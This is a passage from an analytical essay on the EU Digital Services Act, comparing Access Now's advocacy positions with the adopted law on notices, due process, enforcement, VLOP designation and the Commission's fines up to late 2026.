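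| Protect voluntary searches for illegal content | Article 7 protects diligent searches in good faith, but what a platform finds can still create knowledge | Partly won |
| Bar legally required filters and protect encryption | Article 8 contains neither safeguard | Lost |
| **Notices** | | |
| Require an order for actual knowledge, unless content is manifestly illegal | Under Article 16(3), a private notice suffices if illegality is clear without detailed legal examination | Partly won |
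| Separate procedures for different kinds of content | Article 16 sets one basic procedure | Lost |
| No fixed removal deadlines | Article 16 requires "timely" decisions | Won |
| **Due process** | | |
| Warn users and hear them before removal | Article 17 requires reasons only by the time the restriction starts | Lost |
| Explain decisions and allow appeals | Articles 17, 20 and 21 provide reasons, complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement | Won |
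| Keep public authorities out of the trusted flagger system | Article 22 requires independence from platforms only | Lost |
| **Transparency** | | |
| Report moderation staff by language | Article 42 requires this of VLOPs, for official EU languages | Won |
| Ban advertising that tracks behaviour | Article 26 bans profiling with sensitive data | Partly won |
| Give NGOs access to platform data | Article 40 opens public data to qualified non-profit researchers, but vetted access to other data requires a research organisation | Partly won |
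| **VLOP duties** | | |
| Assess effects on all human rights before harm occurs | Article 34 covers fundamental rights and requires assessment before critical new functions; Article 35 requires mitigation | Partly won |
| Publish a summary of the assessment | Article 42 requires publication, with some redactions | Won |
| Limit crisis powers | Article 36 adds the Board and a time limit | Partly won |
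| Have the Fundamental Rights Agency audit platforms | Article 37 lets platforms hire independent auditors | Lost |
| Turn recommender systems off by default | Article 38 requires an option without profiling but no opt-in | Partly won |

On languages, the law was narrower than the Alliance's global aims. Platforms must count their moderators for official EU languages such as Maltese, but not for Arabic, and Article 34 covers only risks in the EU. The Alliance also objected unsuccessfully to the 24-hour benchmark, which recital 87 still mentions.

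### When does a notice create knowledge?

Article 16(3) contains the most important change from the Commission's draft. Under the draft, any complete notice gave the host actual knowledge. Under the adopted wording, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a notice does so only if a diligent host can identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The draft had a weaker form of this idea in a recital. The February 2022 post had listed Parliament's safeguards in the same provision among the points Access Now had strongly advocated.

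The test resembles the 2020 exception for "manifestly illegal" content, which excluded anything that needed further legal or factual analysis. But that exception was narrower, because it covered only clearly defined types of content and required independent review. Article 16(3) applies to every kind of illegal content and rules out only a *detailed* legal examination, so a host may have to do some legal analysis. It doesn't mention factual analysis, although a host can hardly identify a false accusation as illegal without knowing whether it is false.

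Under both standards, a platform can leave a doubtful post online without losing its exemption because of the notice. But the platform has to judge which cases are doubtful, and a court may later disagree. In the earlier calculation, a company removed any post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If it now expects a court to find the notice clear enough in only one case out of ten, its expected liability falls to a tenth of what it was, and the threshold rises to about 1%. That is an improvement, but a company that considers only its own costs would still remove many lawful posts.

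### A defamation complaint under both models

Suppose a tenant writes on a large social network that a landlord has kept six tenants' deposits without cause. The landlord reports the post as defamatory, saying the accusation is false.

Under the 2020 procedure, the platform would forward the complaint to the tenant and wait a week. The tenant might reply with letters from the other tenants. The platform would then decide whether to remove the post, but would face no liability for keeping it online unless a court or independent body ordered its removal. The landlord might therefore have to sue to get an enforceable result.

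Under the adopted law, the platform confirms that it has received the landlord's notice and applies Article 16(3). It can't tell from the post whether the landlord returned the deposits, so the notice probably does not give it knowledge of illegal content. If it keeps the post, it must tell the landlord, who then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The landlord can also go to court or to an out-of-court dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The outcome may change if the landlord attaches a judgment finding the same accusation false, because that makes the illegality much easier to see.

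If the platform removes the post instead, the tenant may not learn of the complaint until then. The tenant has the same routes of appeal, even when the platform relies on its own rules against harassment. The adopted law therefore gives the landlord more options than the 2020 procedure did, but the tenant loses the week to answer. The platform could still ask the tenant first, and in a doubtful case Article 16(3) makes this safer than the Commission's draft would have.

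### HateAid's case for stronger duties

HateAid considered the same problem from the perspective of people who report content. It was supporting the German politician Renate Künast, who was suing Facebook over a fake quotation attributed to her. Facebook argued that it did not generally have to find copies and that victims could report each one. HateAid replied that this left victims searching for copies for the rest of their lives, when Facebook had the technology to find them easily. It therefore asked negotiators to reject Parliament's changes to Article 7, including the one the Alliance was defending.

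The Alliance answered that the context can change when people reshare a post, for instance in journalism or satire. This is a good reason not to delete every copy automatically, but a weaker reason to make Künast herself find identical copies that present the quotation as real, since software could find them and a person could check the context. Article 8 of the adopted law leaves room for this approach because it still permits specific orders.

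HateAid also wanted people who report content to be able to appeal when a platform does nothing. Articles 20 and 21 give them that right, which HateAid welcomed in *Turning point for Big Tech accountability, but EU fails to protect women* (2022). Its main disappointment was the loss of a proposed article that would have required pornography platforms to remove illegal images without delay, improve their moderation and verify uploaders. HateAid said that women whose intimate images had been shared without consent would suffer as a result.

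Access Now had welcomed the end of the phone registration requirement because the requirement reduced anonymity and, in its view, would not have dealt adequately with the abuse. That objection has force, since compulsory registration would also have created records of people who lawfully upload pornography. But it does not apply to faster removal or better moderation, which negotiators could have kept, and on those points HateAid had the stronger case. A host often cannot tell from an intimate image whether the person in it agreed to publication, so it might not consider the image manifestly illegal under the 2020 model or clearly illegal under Article 16(3), and the image can spread in the meantime.

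### What the closed negotiations hide

The secrecy of the trilogue makes it hard to tell who influenced these results. Silva (2022) reports in *Digital Services Act negotiations show the urgency to open up EU policy-making* that the institutions did not publish the dates, agendas or notes of the meetings, or the proposals that negotiators discussed. They rejected requests for documents or answered them only after the talks had ended. The last session took nearly 16 hours, and the public waited 53 days to see exactly what the negotiators had agreed. Silva also reports that Google, Spotify and a music industry federation had up-to-date knowledge of the talks when they lobbied governments.

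The crisis mechanism is the provision that civil society most likely influenced. Organisations protested publicly on 12 April, and less than two weeks later negotiators had added a role for the Board and a three-month limit. EDRi's *EU negotiators approve good DSA, but more work is needed* gives campaigners much of the credit for the Board's role. But national governments also had an interest in this change, because it gave their regulators a vote. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know who proposed the wording, when, and what the other side received in return.

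Other gains are also hard to attribute. Global Witness' *Brussels takes on Big Tech* credits campaigners with extending data access to civil society organisations, and Access Now's July guide notes that many of its own recommendations "found their way to the new rules". Access Now had asked for wider data access in May 2021, but that does not show whose request persuaded the negotiators. The losses are just as hard to explain. Parliament may have given up its encryption safeguards in exchange for the advertising ban, or the Council may have refused them.

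Falkner's *EU Policy Choices in the Digital Services Act* (2026) compares the options in the public debate with the final law and finds that the EU hardly fits its reputation as a distinctly "rights-driven" regulator. Access Now was more favourable, judging that the EU had put fundamental rights at the centre of the law. Falkner's comparison can show which positions the law resembles, but not the bargaining that produced it.

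## Her views on enforcement, 2020 to the present

The Commission's December 2020 draft put each platform mainly under the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, of the country where it had its EU headquarters. In a statement published the day the draft came out, Access Now compared this rule to the GDPR's "one-stop shop" and objected that it favoured platforms over their users.

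### The GDPR's one-stop shop

Access Now explained the comparison in an unsigned post of 9 December 2021. If someone in Latvia complains to the Latvian data protection authority about Facebook, the Irish authority leads the investigation and consults the Latvian one, because Facebook's main EU establishment is in Ireland. Facebook deals with one regulator, while the person who complained may have to go through several authorities and courts. Companies can also pick the regulator they prefer, and complaints then pile up in one country. Access Now accepted that the authorities lacked money and staff, but it put more blame on the system, in which authorities communicated badly, had no strict deadlines and followed different national procedures.

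Ireland would have been a bottleneck under the DSA too. Ireland's coordinator is the national regulator for 17 of the 28 services on the European Commission's list of very large platforms and search engines, updated on 6 November 2026.

The adopted law avoids this for the largest services. Only the Commission can enforce their extra duties, and it can also take on cases about their ordinary duties. National coordinators supervise all other services. *Putting the DSA into Practice*, a collection by legal scholars, links this centralised design to the GDPR's failures.

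Access Now warned in the December 2021 post that putting the Commission, an executive body, in charge of VLOPs could create a "democratic deficit". Nobody had explained which unit would do the work or what would keep it independent. Some members of Parliament wanted to let the Commission remove content directly after repeated violations. Access Now preferred cooperation between regulators, with clear deadlines and common procedures.

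The GDPR also relies on cooperation between regulators, so any faster enforcement under the DSA would have had to come from its deadlines. Access Now expected these to produce decisions "within months". But the draft only gave a national coordinator two months to send its assessment of a suspected infringement and explain what it planned to do. Neither the draft nor the adopted law set a deadline for finishing the investigation.

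### The May 2021 amendments on regulators

Seven months before that post, Access Now proposed its own changes to the enforcement chapter, in the document that lists Pírková as the contact.

| Proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| An independent enforcement unit within the Commission | The Commission itself enforces; Article 50 requires independence only of national coordinators |
| A Board president elected from its members | The Commission chairs the Board, without a vote |
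| A right for complainants to be heard, and an answer within three months | Article 53 gives both sides a right to be heard, but sets no deadline |
| Complaints by NGOs on a user's behalf | Articles 53 and 86 allow this for non-profit bodies |
| Compensation for users | Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage or loss |
| A formal role for NGOs in recommending that proceedings begin | No such role |

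Access Now's proposals on complaints were much more successful than its proposals on institutions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) lists a right to compensation alongside fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but users must still prove their losses.

Some of the institutional proposals were hard to apply. The independent unit would have been part of the Commission, and the amendments had no rules on who would appoint its head or control its budget. The Board's members would have elected its president, but so would a committee of Parliament. The president could not also have led a national regulator, although the Board consists of national regulators.

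The amendments also kept the country-of-establishment rule for the companies Access Now was most worried about. They would have changed jurisdiction only for services with no EU establishment, placing them under the authorities of the country where a user lived. Facebook and Google, which had their EU headquarters in Ireland, would have stayed under Ireland's coordinator.

Access Now also wanted data protection authorities to enforce the parts of the DSA that concern personal data. The DSA does not require this, and Tech Policy Press's *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* finds that the institutions enforcing the DSA and data protection law still lack alignment.

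### Could the EU block a platform?

A concrete case for the concern about the Commission's power arose in July 2023, before the DSA's duties for very large online platforms applied. During riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron raised the possibility of blocking social media. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA, then suggested that the new law could justify blocking platforms that failed to remove hateful content.

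Access Now and 65 other organisations asked him to clarify. They also objected to a French bill that would have required web browsers to block sites. In Access Now's *DSA Is Not A Censorship Tool*, Pírková said the law was "designed to uphold the rights of millions of people" and that suggesting otherwise was misleading and dangerous.

The DSA allows blocking only at the end of a long procedure in Articles 51 and 82. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers over a very large online platform, including fines, and the infringement must continue and cause serious harm. The Commission can then ask the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform is established to act. The coordinator first requires the company's management to adopt a plan to end the infringement. If that fails, and the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator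 can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks, and the court can allow extensions.

Breton could not have used the DSA to block a platform quickly during a riot. But the organisations slightly overstated the law's limits when they asked him to confirm that it never allows a shutdown as a sanction for leaving hateful content online. If a platform persistently ignored incitement to murder, for instance, a court might eventually find that the conditions for a shutdown were met.

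### Breton's letters during the Israel–Hamas war

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Breton published letters warning the heads of several platforms about illegal content and disinformation and asking for answers within 24 hours. On 17 October, Access Now and other organisations told him in a letter that the DSA treats illegal and harmful content differently and contains no such deadlines.

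Breton addressed his reply, signed on 27 November, to Pírková by name. He wrote that armed conflict called for extreme vigilance, and that the Commission had given platforms time to prepare, including through "stress tests". In his letters to the platforms, he had pointed out specific risks and asked them to comply with their existing obligations. He argued that the Commission's first enforcement steps had a clear legal basis because they responded to the platforms' own risk assessments and to credible signs that people could abuse their systems.

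He agreed that the DSA was not about classifying individual posts as illegal or harmful, and said its purpose was to make platforms deal with systemic risks and follow their own policies. He said the Commission could set deadlines for requests for information, as authorities normally do, and that platforms could ask for more time. He also defended the Commission's advice to member states to set up their part of the enforcement system before the February 2024 deadline and to use the terrorist content regulation, which Pírková had opposed. Finally, he invited the organisations to a roundtable.

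Breton was right about formal requests for information, which the Commission sent to X on 12 October and to Meta and TikTok a week later. But his public letters set a 24-hour deadline outside that procedure. Although they did not order anyone to delete a post, a company that expects Breton to investigate it has good reason to delete doubtful posts anyway. Pírková had described the same incentive in 2020, when it came from the threat of liability.

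In January 2024 Access Now and ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, welcomed Breton's assurance that enforcement would respect fundamental rights, and asked for a precise interpretation of the law. In August, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the DSA. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and EFF then called on him to stop politicising enforcement and to rely on evidence. Breton held that the DSA applied to popular accounts and live events as it did to anything else on the platform. But the Commission said he had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president, which supported the organisations' complaint. Breton left the Commission the following month.

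### Which platforms count as very large?

Pírková also worked on making the law effective. Her Access Now profile lists a post of 4 May 2023 that questioned how platforms counted their users. Those counts decide which services pass the threshold of 45 million users for very large online platforms (VLOPs), but the Commission relied on companies to report them and had not told companies how to count.

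Access Now's *VLOPs or flops* compared the reported figures with other data. Pornhub reported 33 million users in the EU, although its site had 2.5 billion visits worldwide in March 2023. Telegram reported 38 million, but Access Now estimated at least 135 million. Access Now also questioned the figures from Discord and the second-hand marketplace Vinted, and asked the Commission for clear instructions.

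These comparisons gave the Commission reasons to investigate, but they did not prove that the companies had under-reported their user numbers. One person can visit a site many times a month, and the Pornhub figure was global. Telegram's figure could be low because the DSA's platform rules cover its public channels but not private chats, which Access Now had asked Parliament to keep out of the law.

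In December 2023 the Commission designated Pornhub a very large online platform (VLOP) after determining for itself that the site had more than 45 million users. Access Now's *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable* welcomed this but objected that Telegram and Spotify were missing from the Commission's list. In November 2026 the list did not include Telegram, Spotify, Discord or Vinted. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, argues that the Commission miscalculated, according to the news site heise online.

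Later reporting supports the request for a counting method. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter reported in August 2026 that the method was still unclear and that companies were waiting for the EU courts to rule on it.

### The impact assessment paper

Pírková drafted her most detailed proposal on enforcement, *Towards meaningful fundamental rights impact assessments under the DSA*, with Marlena Wisniak and Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Access Now and ECNL published it in September 2023, just after the first very large online platforms had to start assessing their risks. The DSA does not explain how to study effects on fundamental rights, so the paper proposed a way to do so.

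It recommended that platforms first map their effects on every right in the EU Charter and then select the most serious effects for closer study. A company that instead starts by choosing a few rights can leave out the ones its business harms most. Platforms would also have to publish their reasons and method so that outsiders could check the selection.

The paper also called for a broad assessment in other ways. A map service that falls under the DSA because people post reviews on it should assess all its features, including navigation. Platforms should consider people who never use them, such as Roma who face violence that others incite online. They should also study the side effects of their safety measures, since a filter that removes terrorist videos might delete a journalist's evidence of war crimes.

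The paper gave platforms a common structure and asked them to consult affected communities regularly. Its authors also consulted companies and showed parts of the draft to Google, Meta, TikTok, Wikimedia and Discord. But its proposed scope was very wide. A platform would have to assess all negative effects "directly linked" to its service, including police searches of public posts. A company could write hundreds of pages without addressing whether its recommender system causes harm.

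ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* shows that platforms have yet to do much of this. ECNL still asks them to back up their claims with information, explain how consultations changed their assessments, and pay more consistent attention to different languages and countries.

The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements points to another weakness, which is that describing a risk does not force a company to reduce it. A better template would not change that. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, the Commission said that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. The assessments did give the Commission a record to use against Meta, which can still respond before any final decision.

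### The rule-of-law checklist

In January 2025, Access Now released a checklist that Pírková wrote with her colleagues Agneris Sampieri and Aymen Zaghdoudi for governments outside the EU that wanted their own platform laws. *Platform accountability and human rights*, the post that introduced the checklist, warned that states could harm people's rights if they copied the DSA without the safeguards around it.

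In *Platform accountability* (2024), Pírková, Sampieri and Zaghdoudi asked governments to secure independent courts, transparent lawmaking, a free civil society and data protection before regulating platforms. As minimum standards, they said the regulator should be free of government control and answer to parliament or another legitimate overseer, its head should serve a fixed term, and only independent courts should be able to overturn its decisions.

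The Commission would have trouble meeting the first standard because it enforces the DSA and is the EU's executive. A footnote presents the EU as an example but covers only the national coordinators and the Board. It describes the Board as independent, although the Commission chairs it. The checklist also rejects blocking entire platforms, even in a state of emergency, whereas the DSA lets a court do so temporarily.

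The checklist is the last work on platform regulation listed on her archived Access Now profile. The profile's latest entries are a February 2025 statement on freedom of expression and a 6 May 2025 post on threats to press freedom, and Access Now gives no later employer for her. An undated speaker biography for the POINT conference lists her as working at Access Now and adds that she served on a Council of Europe expert committee on generative AI and freedom of expression. Access Now has continued to criticise the Commission since May 2025, but those statements are not evidence of her views.

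### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by early November 2026. Its own list gives the dates.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |

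Centralised enforcement has produced results, but slowly. In November 2025, before the first fine, DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* examined why enforcement was taking so long and considered geopolitics as one influence. Access Now had accused Breton of letting politics make enforcement too aggressive. Politics could also make the Commission too cautious, for example if it feared a trade dispute with the United States. An independent unit would have offered some protection against both kinds of political influence.

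National enforcement has also been delayed. In Czechia, the lower house of parliament passed the DSA law only in November 2026, more than two and a half years late (Domácí Politika, *142 poslanců poslalo zákon o digitální ekonomice do Senátu*, 2026). Two of the largest pornography platforms, XVideos and XNXX, are based there, so it matters that the Commission can act against them itself.

The fines do not show the Commission using its power to suppress lawful speech. It fined X over misleading blue check marks, a faulty advertising archive and poor access to data for researchers. The Temu case concerned illegal products. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that AliExpress had failed to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods. Temu's compliance plan includes checking whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under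 European digital law*, 2026).

US officials nevertheless accuse the EU of censorship. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four others from the United States, including the two heads of HateAid, accusing them of pressuring American platforms to suppress opinions. The best evidence for this accusation is Breton's public letters, which Pírková's organisation had criticised long before. The fines and the range of companies the Commission supervises are evidence against it. Steve Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, notes that nearly half of the companies running very large online platforms or search engines are not American. The question remains open, though, because the DSA also requires platforms to reduce risks to civic discourse, which can involve lawful posts.

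Some results relate to Pírková's earlier complaints. In 2020 she and Pallero criticised Facebook for hiding the form for reporting content under Germany's NetzDG. On 30 November 2026, EUbusiness reported in *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* that Meta had promised easily accessible complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram. The DSA's non-binding out-of-court procedure, which the European Commission describes as faster and cheaper than going to court, partly addresses the problem of overloaded courts.

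Access to data has been harder to get. AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!* reported that X regularly refused to provide public data and that the tools Meta and TikTok offered had many faults. The fine on X addressed part of this problem. According to Wikipedia, researchers have also been able to apply for unpublished platform data since 29 October 2025. They need approval from the coordinator in the platform's country of establishment, which for most of the largest services is Ireland. AlgorithmWatch had already asked how the Irish regulator would cope with all the requests, so the bottleneck Access Now feared in 2020 could still appear.
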